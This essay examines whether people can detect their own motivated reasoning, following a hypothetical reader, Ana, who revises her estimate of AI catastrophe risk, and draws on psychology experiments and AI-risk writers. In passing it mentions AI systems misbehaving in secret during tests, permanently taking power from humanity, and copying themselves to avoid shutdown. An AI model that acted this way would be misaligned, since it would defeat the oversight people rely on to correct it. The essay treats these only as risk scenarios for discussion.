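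They also suspected more bias in another student the further that student's predictions were from what they would expect a typical student to say, with a correlation of 0.45. They didn't apply this test to their own predictions, where the correlation was −0.01. In a second experiment, in which 127 students considered ratings of traits such as intelligence and likability, the correlations were 0.39 for other people and 0.09 for themselves. These correlations come from groups of only about 30 people, and someone may make an unusual prediction because they know something unusual, not because they are biased. But Ana would probably be suspicious of a friend whose estimate was far from everyone else's, and she may not apply the same test to herself.

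People can even see a personal stake as an advantage. In another of these experiments, college athletes considered a panel that would decide whether recreational athletes could use the varsity weight room. Varsity and recreational athletes each thought that belonging to their own group would help a panel member see the issue more clearly, and that belonging to the other group would make a member see it less clearly. Similarly, Ana may feel that having been frightened and got over it helps her understand the risk better than people who were never frightened or who still are.

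Ehrlinger and colleagues accept that people can sometimes detect a motive by introspection. A parent who umpires their child's baseball game will probably remember how hard it was to call the child out. The parent noticed the wish to favor the child because duty required acting against it. Ana might have noticed a wish for comfort if she had been forcing herself to raise her estimate, but such a wish wouldn't have made it hard to lower the estimate to 10%.

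### Yoshua Bengio's earlier lack of concern

In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his part in developing modern AI, describes a motive in his own thinking about AI risk. He recalls reading a draft of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of superhuman AI. He followed the arguments but continued his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

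At the time, he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He expected society to benefit a great deal before any danger arrived, and it seemed hard to design safety measures for systems nobody had imagined yet. If a friend had asked him in 2019 why he wasn't more worried, he could have sincerely given these reasons, and many of his colleagues would have agreed.

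When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and he came to think human-level AI was probably 5 to 20 years away. Only after changing his mind did he explain his earlier thinking in terms of motive, and his explanation has become blunter over time. His 2023 essay describes a general human tendency to find comfort in reassuring arguments. In January 2026 he told a reporter that "motivated cognition" had kept him from certain thoughts about his research until he wondered whether his children would have a future. That October, in the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that he had believed "what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved.

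By his account, new evidence and concern for his family changed his mind, not a search for his own motives. Once he had given up the old belief, he also had less to lose by admitting why he had held it. His explanation could be right, but it could also be the kind of inference Nisbett and Wilson described. Someone who knows about motivated reasoning and has missed something important can easily explain the mistake that way, whether or not motivation was the main cause.

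Bengio has since made a comforting revision too. In a January interview, reported in Goldman's *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026), he mainly discussed his optimism, which had risen "by a big margin" in a year, and credited his own research on AI systems without hidden goals. In Goldman's report, he names a motive behind his old view but doesn't raise the possibility of one behind his new optimism. That isn't evidence that the optimism is motivated, and the research may well justify it. He had also written in 2023 that biases were probably still affecting his thinking. But in September, BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reported his call for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. He could believe that a technical solution exists and still doubt that the world will use it in time.

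### What "I found no motive" is worth

Suppose Ana searches her memory of the month and finds no sign of a wish. We can use the correlations from the study of 11 biases to estimate roughly how much this should reassure her. The estimate is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how well people report the motives behind a change in their catastrophe estimate.

Let's assume that self-reports and actual influence follow bell curves, and count Ana as motivated if a wish influenced her more than it influences the typical person. She then has a 50% chance of being motivated before she searches. The table shows that chance after she searches.

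| Result of Ana's search | If the correlation is 0.3 | If the correlation is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| No motive, when half of all people find none | 40% | 35% |
| No motive, when 80% of people find none | 46% | 44% |
| A motive, when 80% of people find none | 67% | 75% |

The second row is closer to the ballot studies, where about 80% of the ratings were the minimum. With a correlation of 0.45, about 70% of motivated people and about 90% of unmotivated people would find nothing, so finding nothing would divide the odds that Ana was motivated by only 1.3. The reports in the first two rows track bias equally well, but finding nothing is less informative when almost everyone finds nothing.

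If Ana found a motive, the odds that her change of mind was motivated would roughly triple, because few unmotivated people would report one. These figures may overstate how well introspection would work for her, since participants in the ballot studies answered right after each decision and Ana is looking back over a month. If the forecasting studies are a better guide, her search may not change the 50%.

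The effect on her catastrophe estimate is even smaller. That estimate was 14%, based on an even chance that wishful thinking had lowered it from 18% to 10%. Using the 0.45 column, finding no motive would lower it to about 13.5%, and finding one would raise it to 16%.

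## Can structured self-questioning do what introspection cannot?

Searching her memory barely changed Ana's estimate. She could also ask how a wish to be reassured would have affected her reading. Someone whose wish made them go easy on reassuring essays would have been harder on the same reasoning if it had led to a frightening conclusion. Ana can try to imagine how she would have judged it then, without observing the wish itself. Julia Galef, who co-founded an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, collected several such questions in her 2021 book *The Scout Mindset*.

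In Galef's selective sceptic test, you imagine that a piece of evidence had supported the other side and ask how credible you would find it then. Galef describes using the test while writing her book, when she came across a study claiming that people get on better in life if they defend their beliefs than if they question them, which was the opposite of her thesis. She looked for flaws in its methods and found some. Then she asked what she would have done if the study had agreed with her, and realised that she would have put it in the book. She checked the studies she was planning to cite just as strictly and had to discard most of them.

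Galef didn't need to know her own motives for this to work. Imagining the other result gave her a reason to recheck particular studies, and anyone could have found the flaws she found in them.

Ana could try it on the paper whose testers failed to make an AI system misbehave in secret. If the same testers, using the same methods, had caught the system misbehaving, would she have called the tests artificial? If she thinks so, she should ask whether they are also too artificial for a pass to mean much. She had put the chance that the tests were good at 56%. If she lowered that to 30%, a dangerous system would pass about 73% of the time, and the paper would lower her estimate of the chance of danger from 30% to 24%, instead of to 18%.

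### The death penalty experiments

The best experimental support for this kind of question comes from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which built on a 1979 experiment described in *Evaluating Empirical Research Methods* (Robbennolt, 2002). Participants in the 1979 experiment either supported the death penalty and believed it deterred murder, or opposed it and doubted that it did. Everyone read about two studies, one that found a deterrent effect and one that didn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared states with and without it. Both camps thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing. A preference for one method could not explain this, because the researchers switched which method produced which result.

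In 1984, Lord and colleagues had students rate studies on the death penalty. One group got no further instructions, and another was told to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. A third group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if exactly the same study had produced the opposite result. The psychologist Tom Stafford reports in *How to overcome bias* (Mind Hacks, 2017) that students who tried to be unbiased still favoured the study they agreed with. Those who considered the opposite result did not, and their views on the death penalty didn't become more extreme.

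A second experiment looked at how people check their impression of someone's personality. People who want to find out whether a stranger is outgoing tend to ask questions that suit an outgoing person, such as how she would liven up a party. Here too, getting people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than telling them to be fair. Participants probably weren't just trying to please the researchers, because the instruction to be fair made it more obvious what the researchers wanted. But Lord and colleagues had only 150 participants across both experiments, divided among several groups.

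Most people already believe they are being fair, so it isn't surprising that the instruction to be fair achieved so little. Robbennolt describes an experiment by Jonathan Koehler in which graduate students in the sciences judged the quality of research reports. 83% said that a study's result should not affect such judgments, and 64% said it hadn't affected theirs. Those who denied any influence were influenced as much as those who admitted it. Redding and Reppucci found a similar bias in state judges, who gave more weight to research on the death penalty when its findings matched their own attitudes, though the bias was more widespread among law students.

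Later studies have confirmed the bias more clearly than the remedy. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, 662 people rated two studies of violent video games. Those who believed the games are harmful rated the study that found an effect 4.71 on average and the one that didn't 3.21, while sceptics rated them 3.36 and 4.15. But in three large survey experiments, Guess and Coppock (2020) found no sign that unwelcome evidence pushes people's views further in the opposite direction. Preventing that reaction may therefore be less of an achievement than it seemed in 1984.

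Researchers have also tried the method on anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less affected by a suggested value if they first listed arguments against it. The results in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* were weaker. Participants who considered the opposite of a high anchor lowered their rating of a supplier's costs from 6.21 to 5.75 and their stated chance of using the supplier again from about 74% to 68%, but rated its service about the same. Neither drop would be statistically significant at the usual threshold on a two-sided test.

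According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, considering the opposite may work simply because people split the difference between the two possibilities, or because they feel less certain and move toward the middle. In the death penalty experiment, either response would have looked like a complete cure. The researchers had arranged the methods so that neither study deserved a better rating on average, so anything that evened out the ratings brought people closer to the right answer.

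Ana's evidence wasn't arranged like that. If considering the opposite leads her to split the difference between 10% and 30%, she will end up at 20% regardless of what her reading justified. She will learn more if she uses the technique as Galef did, to decide which papers to reread.

### Ana as a stranger

In Galef's outsider test, you imagine somebody else has stepped into your situation and ask what they would do. Her example is Intel in 1985, when the company was losing money on the memory chips that had made its name. Andy Grove, its president, asked Gordon Moore, its chief executive, what a new boss would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said he would get out of memory chips. Grove suggested they walk out the door, come back in and do it themselves.

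Ana can imagine giving her essays and her notes on the conversation with the engineer to a stranger who has never lain awake worrying about AI and so has no reason to want the answer to be 10%. But Ana has to decide what the stranger would conclude, and she can base that only on her own opinion of the essays. Grove and Moore already knew that the memory business was failing, and imagining a successor let them say so. Ana has no answer that she is reluctant to admit, unless she privately thinks 10% is too low, in which case the test may well bring it out.

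The status quo test is meant mainly for decisions. You imagine that you are not in your current situation and ask whether you would choose it. A man who hesitates to move to another city for a good job could imagine that he already lives there, and ask whether he would give up the job to come back.

Ana can also apply the test to her probability. She thinks her month of reading divided her odds by 3.9. If she had started at 10%, the same reading should have taken her to about 3%. But she may feel that those essays would have barely moved someone who started at 10%. In that case, she doesn't really believe they were strong enough to divide anyone's odds by 3.9, and something else must have contributed to her own drop.

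That something need not be a wish. Ana may think 30% was too high from the start and that the essays merely prompted her to correct it. She may also have other reasons, from before that month, to think 3% is too low. But she has found a discrepancy without having to remember how she felt, and she can look for its cause.

### Who imagines the alternative

All of these tests are weak because if Ana wants the answer to be 10%, that wish can also bias how she imagines the stranger, the failed test and the month that started at 10%. This is Kornblith's argument about reflection applied to imagination. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier similarly thinks that people who reason about a topic alone mostly find arguments for their own side, as Quartz's *The trick to persuading people you’re right, according to experimental psychology* reports.

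The death penalty experiment counts against the strongest version of this objection. Those students also favoured one side when they imagined the opposite result, and their bias still disappeared. Stafford's explanation is that they wanted to be fair but hadn't thought of how things might otherwise have been. If Ana went easy on the reassuring paper because it never occurred to her to doubt it, imagining the opposite result could help her too. But if she would rather not find anything wrong with the paper, she may sincerely tell herself that she would have trusted the tests if the system had failed them, and nobody can check whether that is true.

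*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), by Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Hugo Mercier, describes a way to get people to judge their own reasoning as they would judge another person's. Participants solved a series of reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer, then evaluated other people's arguments about the same problems. On one problem, the researchers misreported the participant's answer and presented the participant's real answer and argument as someone else's. Johansson and Hall had used the same kind of trick with photographs and jam.

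Some participants noticed that the argument was their own. Among those who didn't, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected it. They rejected it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were better at telling their good arguments from their bad ones when they thought a stranger had written them.

These participants also believed they had given a different answer, and some may have been defending it. They had no reason to want any particular solution to a logic problem, so the experiment shows that people are careless with their own arguments, not that their reasoning is motivated. Even so, Ana's reasons for 10% would probably look worse to her if she thought somebody else had written them.

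Ana can't arrange that for herself, because the method works only on people who don't know about the switch. She could copy her reasons into a document under an invented name, but she would know they were hers. If she put them away for a year, she might forget the wording, but she would probably still recognise the conclusion and remember how glad she was to reach it. The selective sceptic test has the same limitation, because she can pretend that the AI system failed the tests but would still know that it passed.

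### When the search stopped

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger of AI, published a series of online essays on reasoning in 2007 and 2008. In "The Bottom Line", he describes two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, and only then fills the space above with reasons. However good those reasons are, they can't make the conclusion more likely to be true, because the arguer would have written it wherever the diamond was. If someone examines the boxes before writing a conclusion, what they write depends on where the diamond is.

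Ana can therefore ask when she first thought of 10%. If she thought of it on the third day and spent the next four weeks collecting reasons for it, she may have been working like the arguer. An early guess does no harm if later reading could have changed it, so she also needs to know whether anything she read afterwards raised her estimate, even briefly. She may not remember well enough to know, as Bem and McConnell's experiment suggests.

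In "Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation", Yudkowsky points out that people decide when to stop looking for evidence as well as how to judge it, and that a wish can affect either decision. He suggests being suspicious if you stop at a comfortable conclusion while more evidence is quick and easy to get. He also suggests being suspicious if the evidence is going against you and you decide you need more, especially if the new evidence would be hard to get and slow to arrive.

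Anyone reading difficult arguments makes errors, some too reassuring and some too alarming. If Ana kept reading while her estimate was 25% and stopped when it reached 10%, she was more likely to stop just after several reassuring errors. This could happen even if she treated both kinds of essay equally. Stopping at a comfortable point would do no harm if she weighed every essay correctly, because each essay would then count the same no matter when she stopped.

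She can check this more easily than her feelings. Perhaps the reassuring paper has a published reply that she never opened, or the engineer offered to introduce her to a colleague who disagrees. If she could read the reply in half an hour but hasn't in the two weeks since she stopped, she should read it, even if she doesn't know why she put it off.

"Leave a Line of Retreat" describes a way to weaken the wish. Yudkowsky suggests that before you decide whether a frightening claim is true, you imagine in detail what you would do if it were. The prospect of losing your job, for example, is less terrifying once you work out how long your savings would last. Ana could imagine living with 18%. She might keep her job, give some money to safety research, stop reading about AI after dinner and see a doctor about her sleep.

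If 18% now seems bearable, Ana can reconsider the essays with less need for a lower number. This is the closest she can get alone to testing whether her revision was motivated, which means asking whether her estimate would change if her wish changed and the evidence didn't. If her estimate rises, the wish may have lowered it before. But remembering that her answer was 10% may keep her near it, and an hour of imagining catastrophe could raise her estimate just by making the danger more vivid.

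Herd, who estimated the size of confirmation bias, recommends noticing when you are reluctant to engage with an argument. He can often trace his own reluctance to his feelings about the people who make the argument, or to how he would feel if it changed his mind. But he says he doesn't know how many of his important biases he catches this way.

This is still introspection, but it is easier for Ana than explaining a whole month would be. She can notice a flinch at an essay's title as it happens, though she may not know whether she dreads the conclusion or has found the writer tiresome before. She could keep a list of the essays she least wants to open and read those next, whatever the reason for her reluctance.

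### Counting what she did

Many of these questions ask Ana how she felt or what she would have done. She can also ask what she actually did, and there is good evidence that biased reading shows in people's behaviour. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried more often to refute them and judged them weaker.

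Charles Taber and Milton Lodge studied this more closely in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), using arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They told participants to set their feelings aside and be objective, timed their reading, and asked them to write down their thoughts. The people with the strongest opinions and the most political knowledge spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with and used most of the extra time to find fault. According to Herd's summary, they had six or more disparaging thoughts about these arguments and only about half a supportive one. People with weaker opinions and less knowledge were more even-handed, but they still had about three times as many thoughts that favoured their own side.

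Ana could look for the same signs in her browser history and the notes she made on the essays, though dated written records would make this easier.

| What Ana might ask herself | What she could count | Innocent reasons for an uneven count |
|---|---|---|
| Was I open to both sides? | Essays she opened from each side | More reassuring essays came out that month |
| Did I read them equally carefully? | Minutes spent and objections noted | The alarming essays were longer or worse argued |
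| Did I talk to a fair range of people? | People she contacted on each side | The engineer lives next door |
| Had I learned enough when I stopped? | Saved essays she never read | She went back to work |

The questions in the first column make it easy for Ana to say yes. The counts can surprise her, and a friend who went through the same history would get the same numbers. Suppose she noted an average of four objections to each alarming essay and one to each reassuring essay. Her memory of trying to be fair doesn't rule out bias, because Taber and Lodge's participants were trying to be fair too.

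Before she blames a wish for comfort, though, she should consider ordinary confirmation bias, which may also explain these experiments. While she was at 30%, confirmation bias should have made her harder on the reassuring essays. If she was harder on the alarming ones from the first few days, confirmation bias doesn't explain it, and a wish for comfort becomes more likely. If she became harder on the alarming ones only in the third week, when she was already at 15%, she may have been defending her new opinion.

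She can't tell from the counts how large the effect was. A four-to-one ratio of objections doesn't mean she should multiply her odds by four, and all four objections may be correct. But she can now look for three more objections to each reassuring essay and see whether they are any good.

### Two ways to set out the same risk

The way Ana divided up the problem may also have lowered her estimate. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He listed six things that would all have to happen and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

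| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in harmful ways once people use them | 65% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
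| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These multiply to about 5%, although he more than doubled that figure soon afterwards. In 2022, Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the opposite approach and listed what he thought must all go right if very capable AI arrives soon. The world has to be in a state where people can use AI to good effect, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisations that build the AI have to be run well enough to use the solution. He thought each of these unlikely and put the risk above 90%.

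Carlsmith and Soares disagree about much more than how to lay out the argument, but the layout affects the risk estimate. A long list of things that must happen before a disaster makes safety seem like the default, and each added step lowers the estimate, whereas each item added to a list of what must go right raises it. Herd says he can reconcile both approaches with his overall estimate, but only with effort, and that accepting either one as it stands would push him strongly towards its conclusion.

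Suppose Ana reached 10% by Carlsmith's method and, like him, gave the first step 65%. She now tries Soares's three conditions and gives each an 85% chance of being met, assuming the earlier ones are. The chance that all three are met is about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe if the AI is built. Multiplying that 39% by the 65% from the first step gives about 25% overall. To get back to 10%, she would have to give each condition about 95%.

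Ana may feel that 85% and 95% both mean "probably fine", yet one leads to 25% and the other to 10%. She has discovered that her opinions are inconsistent. She might resolve this by deciding that the world could fail one of Soares's conditions and still avoid catastrophe, which is a real disagreement with him that she can investigate. Or she might change 85% to 95% because she knows which answer she wants. Writing down all her probabilities for both versions before multiplying any of them would make that harder.

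If the two versions disagree, that doesn't show that she picked the first one for comfort, since she may just have come across Carlsmith's report first. But she can ask whether she looked for another way to set out the problem when her estimate was 30%, and whether she stopped looking once she had one that gave 10%.

### Whether relief gives her away

Ana felt better after her estimate fell, but this alone is hardly evidence either way about whether her change of mind was motivated, because a well-founded drop would have relieved her too.

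The timing of her calm might be more informative. If she felt calmer as soon as she saw a reassuring title, before she had read the argument, the argument can't have calmed her. Suppose this happens in 30% of motivated revisions and 20% of unmotivated ones (both figures are invented). Noticing it would then raise the chance that hers was motivated from 50% to 60%. But Carlsmith's account of his own fear suggests that even the timing of a feeling is hard to interpret.

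In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith describes years in which he accepted the arguments about AI risk but didn't feel afraid. He remembers looking out of a bus at farmland and wondering whether he was supposed to imagine it covered in computers. When he tried the new language models, some part of him was shocked, although he had expected them to improve quickly. He concluded that his gut reactions hadn't reflected information he already had. He compares this with young men who know that war kills people but don't really expect to see their friends die, and with patients who have always known they are mortal but don't feel it until a doctor shows them a scan.

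If feelings can lag behind beliefs by years, Ana's relief in one month may be a late response to something she learned long before. Feelings also respond to how vivid something is. A friendly engineer at a kitchen table may have calmed her more than his arguments warranted, just as a frightening demonstration might have alarmed her too much. And as Carlsmith notes, people quickly get used to things. After a month of going over the same fears, Ana may have been less frightened because they were familiar.

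That last possibility would make her estimate unreliable even if she had no wish for comfort. If she judges how likely a catastrophe is partly by how frightened she feels, her estimate will fall as she gets used to the idea. That change wouldn't count as motivated, but it would have nothing to do with AI.

Carlsmith found it more useful to ask how frightened he would expect to be if highly capable AI systems arrived. His original figures implied that he would still put the risk at only about 8%, but he expected to be much more frightened than that, which was one reason he raised his estimate. He doesn't think people should always defer to what they would feel up close, since someone with a fear of flying will overestimate the danger once on the plane. He also thinks that someone who expects to be reassured later should be less worried now.

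Ana can ask how her 10% estimate would change if a startling new AI system came out next year. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance of a release that would raise her estimate back to 30%, and that she would be right to react that way. To be consistent, her current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Half of 30% is 15%, so her estimate should already be at least 15%, even if a year without such a release would lower it to zero.

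## Do trusted critics see it better?

Ana can't forget that the AI system passed its tests or that she was glad it did. A friend who reviews her reasoning may not care how the tests came out, and people usually see bias more easily in others than in themselves. McKenna tested how well people spot bias in others by showing strangers the election forecasts and ballot decisions of people who had already rated their own bias.

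### What the observers noticed

In Study 3, 281 observers each reviewed the forecasts of one person from the election study. For every race they saw the person's first estimate, the FiveThirtyEight forecast and the revised estimate, and they knew which party the person supported. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much political preferences might have influenced the revision.

Observers gave an average rating of 2.83, while the people themselves had given 2.56. The observers' ratings also followed the motivated pattern missing from the self-ratings. Observers suspected more bias the further people moved after good news for their party, and the less they moved after bad news.

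But the observers knew the person's party, so they knew which news was welcome. They had also been told, unlike the original participants, that preferences can influence someone who shifts very little. Anyone who believes that people welcome good news and resist bad news could then produce the right pattern without any insight into the person. Such an observer would see bias in a stubborn forecaster, who hardly moves for any news, whenever the news was bad, and in one who trusts FiveThirtyEight completely whenever the news was good.

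A friend who knows only that Ana was frightened and lowered her estimate from 30% to 10% has even less evidence to judge by. The friend will probably suspect that her change of mind was motivated, and would suspect it just as much if she had read something decisive.

The ballot task is a better test, because McKenna could count how unevenly each person had treated the two candidates. In Study 5, 384 observers each saw one person's party, ballots and decisions. They again gave higher bias ratings than the people had given themselves, 2.00 against 1.41. But actual bias accounted for only about 5% of the variance in observers' ratings, compared with 24% for self-ratings. By the same bell-curve calculation as for the 11 biases, the more biased of two people would have the higher self-rating about 66% of the time, and the higher observer rating about 57%.

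So the observers were more suspicious but worse at telling who deserved suspicion. Some may have been harsher than others, and McKenna couldn't correct for that because each observer rated only one person. Averaging several observers' ratings of the same person would probably help. McKenna suggests the people counting ballots had no more insight into themselves than an observer would have. But the difference between 24% and 5% suggests otherwise, as does the study of homes and films, in which people described their own choices better than observers did.

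The higher ratings also don't show that observers were closer to the truth. McKenna treats other people's ratings as a reasonable standard, partly because personality research has found that others can judge some of our traits at least as accurately as we do. But a wish that affected one month of reading may not be much like a trait.

Suppose a friend tells Ana that she seems more motivated than most people. If the friend is as accurate as the ballot observers, the chance that a wish influenced her more than it influences the typical person rises from 50% to about 57%. Her catastrophe estimate was 14% when she thought there was an even chance that a wish had influenced her, and it would still be under 15%.

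### How critics go wrong

A friend who still puts the risk at 30% is more likely to call Ana's 10% wishful than a friend who puts it at 8%. Kennedy and Pronin, in *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), found that people who disagree see each other as biased and then act in ways that make the conflict worse, which the other side takes as further evidence of bias, continuing the cycle. If Ana's friend accuses her of wishful thinking, she may bring up the friend's job in AI safety, and they could spend the evening arguing about each other's motives without discussing the tests.

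McKenna's observers were no harsher on supporters of the other party, so disagreement doesn't always have this effect. But critics can be too suspicious even of people they don't disagree with. In the review *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin notes that people tend to overestimate how biased others are.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks what entitles us to discount someone's opinion as biased. Thinking the person is wrong can't be enough, because then we could dismiss anyone who disagreed with us. He borrows an example from David Christensen. You are at a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances, since fathers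 are rarely impartial about their children's playing.

Ballantyne then adds that the father is a professional contest judge, specially trained not to favour his own students. Being a father is now not enough to show that he is biased. To call someone biased, you need good reason to think that some factor usually biases people, that it applies to this person, and that nothing has offset it. You also need to have looked properly for anything that might offset it.

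Ana's friend would have trouble with most of this. Fear pushes people towards comforting beliefs in some experiments but not all, and it can also push them towards alarm. Ana may have known that fear could bias her and deliberately read the alarming essays first. Her friend probably won't ask about that, because people who suspect bias tend to look for more signs of it rather than for anything that might have counteracted it. People also tend to explain others' actions by character rather than circumstances, so if Ana never opened the reply to the reassuring paper, her friend may think she was avoiding it when she had just gone back to work.

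Ballantyne still gives Ana a reason to take her critics seriously. He concludes that because we can rarely show that our opponents are biased, their disagreement should lower our confidence more than it usually does. He compares us to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen without feeling it. Before trusting her fuel calculation, the pilot needs an oxygen detector or some other test that the altitude doesn't affect.

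A friend may judge the paper well even though they can't reliably judge Ana's motives. If someone who knows about such tests thinks a dangerous system would usually pass them, Ana has a reason to reconsider, whether or not anyone is right about why she believed the paper.

### Critics with wishes of their own

The people Ana would most naturally ask may want the same answer she does. A husband who has watched her lie awake for months would like 10% to be right for her sake, and perhaps for his own. Ballantyne mentions evidence that people readily admit to being biased about their friends and children, possibly because they care more about being loyal to them than about looking impartial. McKenna cites work by Golman and colleagues on people's preference for company that shares their beliefs. So Ana's friends may not provide much of a check even if they are all honest.

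In a community worried about AI risk, people may instead wish to believe the risk is high. If Ana works with people who gave up other careers to reduce AI risk, they may not like hearing that she now puts it at a third of her earlier estimate, and she may be reluctant to tell them. Their criticism could still be excellent, since people with a stake in a question often know the most about it.

Asking more people helps less if they all got their opinions from the same place. Ten colleagues who read the same forum and follow the same few researchers could all have picked up the same mistake. Ana would learn more from two critics, one who thinks 10% is too low and one who thinks it is too high, especially where they agree.

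### Two months with the other side

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran an unusually thorough version of this. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI catastrophe and 11 who were worried about it (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, helped to find the worried group, which included AI safety researchers.

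The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. Over eight weeks they debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The researchers moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls, and the two groups and the researchers came up with around 250 possible cruxes.

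| | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Participants who raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| Participants who lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

The table leaves out one sceptic whose estimate rose only because of a typing error at the start. The small movement in the medians also overstates the effect of the criticism. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. One of them had gone from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason, dividing the odds by 3.5. Ana divided hers by 3.9, so a careful person under close questioning can report a drop almost as large as hers. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often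 other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from extinction to AI taking control, and one gave no reason.

All six of these revisions were probably comforting. That isn't suspicious in itself, because the six people had seen the same news. But Rosenberg and colleagues didn't measure anybody's motives, so the project can't show whether two months of criticism would expose a motive.

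By the end, each group could give the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they stayed so far apart. They still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

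One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, evaluators would find AI systems that could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years were 40% and 30%.

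Rosenberg and colleagues also found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. They think this is mostly because a change of mind among people you trust suggests that something new has come to light, but they couldn't rule out a wish to fit in.

Scholars who take part in such projects don't often report a clear change of mind either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of answers described some updating of beliefs and 24% described none. Another 41% amounted to "it's complicated", often because both theories had been refined.

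If Ana spends an evening with a good critic and still thinks 10% is right, she learns very little about her motives. Even well-informed people who had worked on the question for weeks and understood each other mostly kept their original views.

### People who mean it

If Ana doesn't know anyone who disagrees with her, she could ask her husband to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has spent much of her career comparing devil's advocates with people who really disagree. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes an experiment in which people considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low sum. In some groups, a third person argued for a high sum, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers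 scripted all the arguments and kept them identical in both versions.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate mainly led them to think of more support for the view they already held. The paper's own experiment counted the solutions people came up with and rated their quality. It compared a sincere dissenter with devil's advocates whose real opinion was unknown, was the opposite of what they argued, or was the same. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

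Oddly, an advocate who truly held the assigned view still did worse. Perhaps once people know that someone is playing a part, they treat the arguments as part of the exercise. The advocate may also not try very hard. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, points out that a devil's advocate has little to gain from pressing an unpopular case and often lets the majority win. It recommends bringing in people who know different things.

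None of these experiments tested whether a dissenter can spot someone else's motive. They do suggest that Ana would think harder about the paper if her critic really believed it was weak. Ideally she would find someone who designs tests for AI systems and has doubts about this one.

If Ana can't find a real opponent, she could copy an investment firm that Nemeth describes in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. After the firm decides to buy a stock, its staff spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then must answer questions about the memo. Nemeth regards this as close to real dissent because the writer has to take the possibility of error seriously. The same wish that may have affected Ana's reading could also affect her memo, so she would still need someone else to question her about it.

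### Asking a chatbot

Ana can find a chatbot more easily than a sincere opponent, and she can talk to it at any hour. It may also shift beliefs that people want to hold. Earlier experiments found that people's belief in conspiracy theories dropped by a large and lasting amount after a conversation with a chatbot that answered their own reasons with evidence. Psychologists had often assumed that believers resist evidence because the theories meet some psychological need. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested whether the effect depended on people knowing that they were talking to a machine, which they might see as politically neutral. The conversations still reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human.

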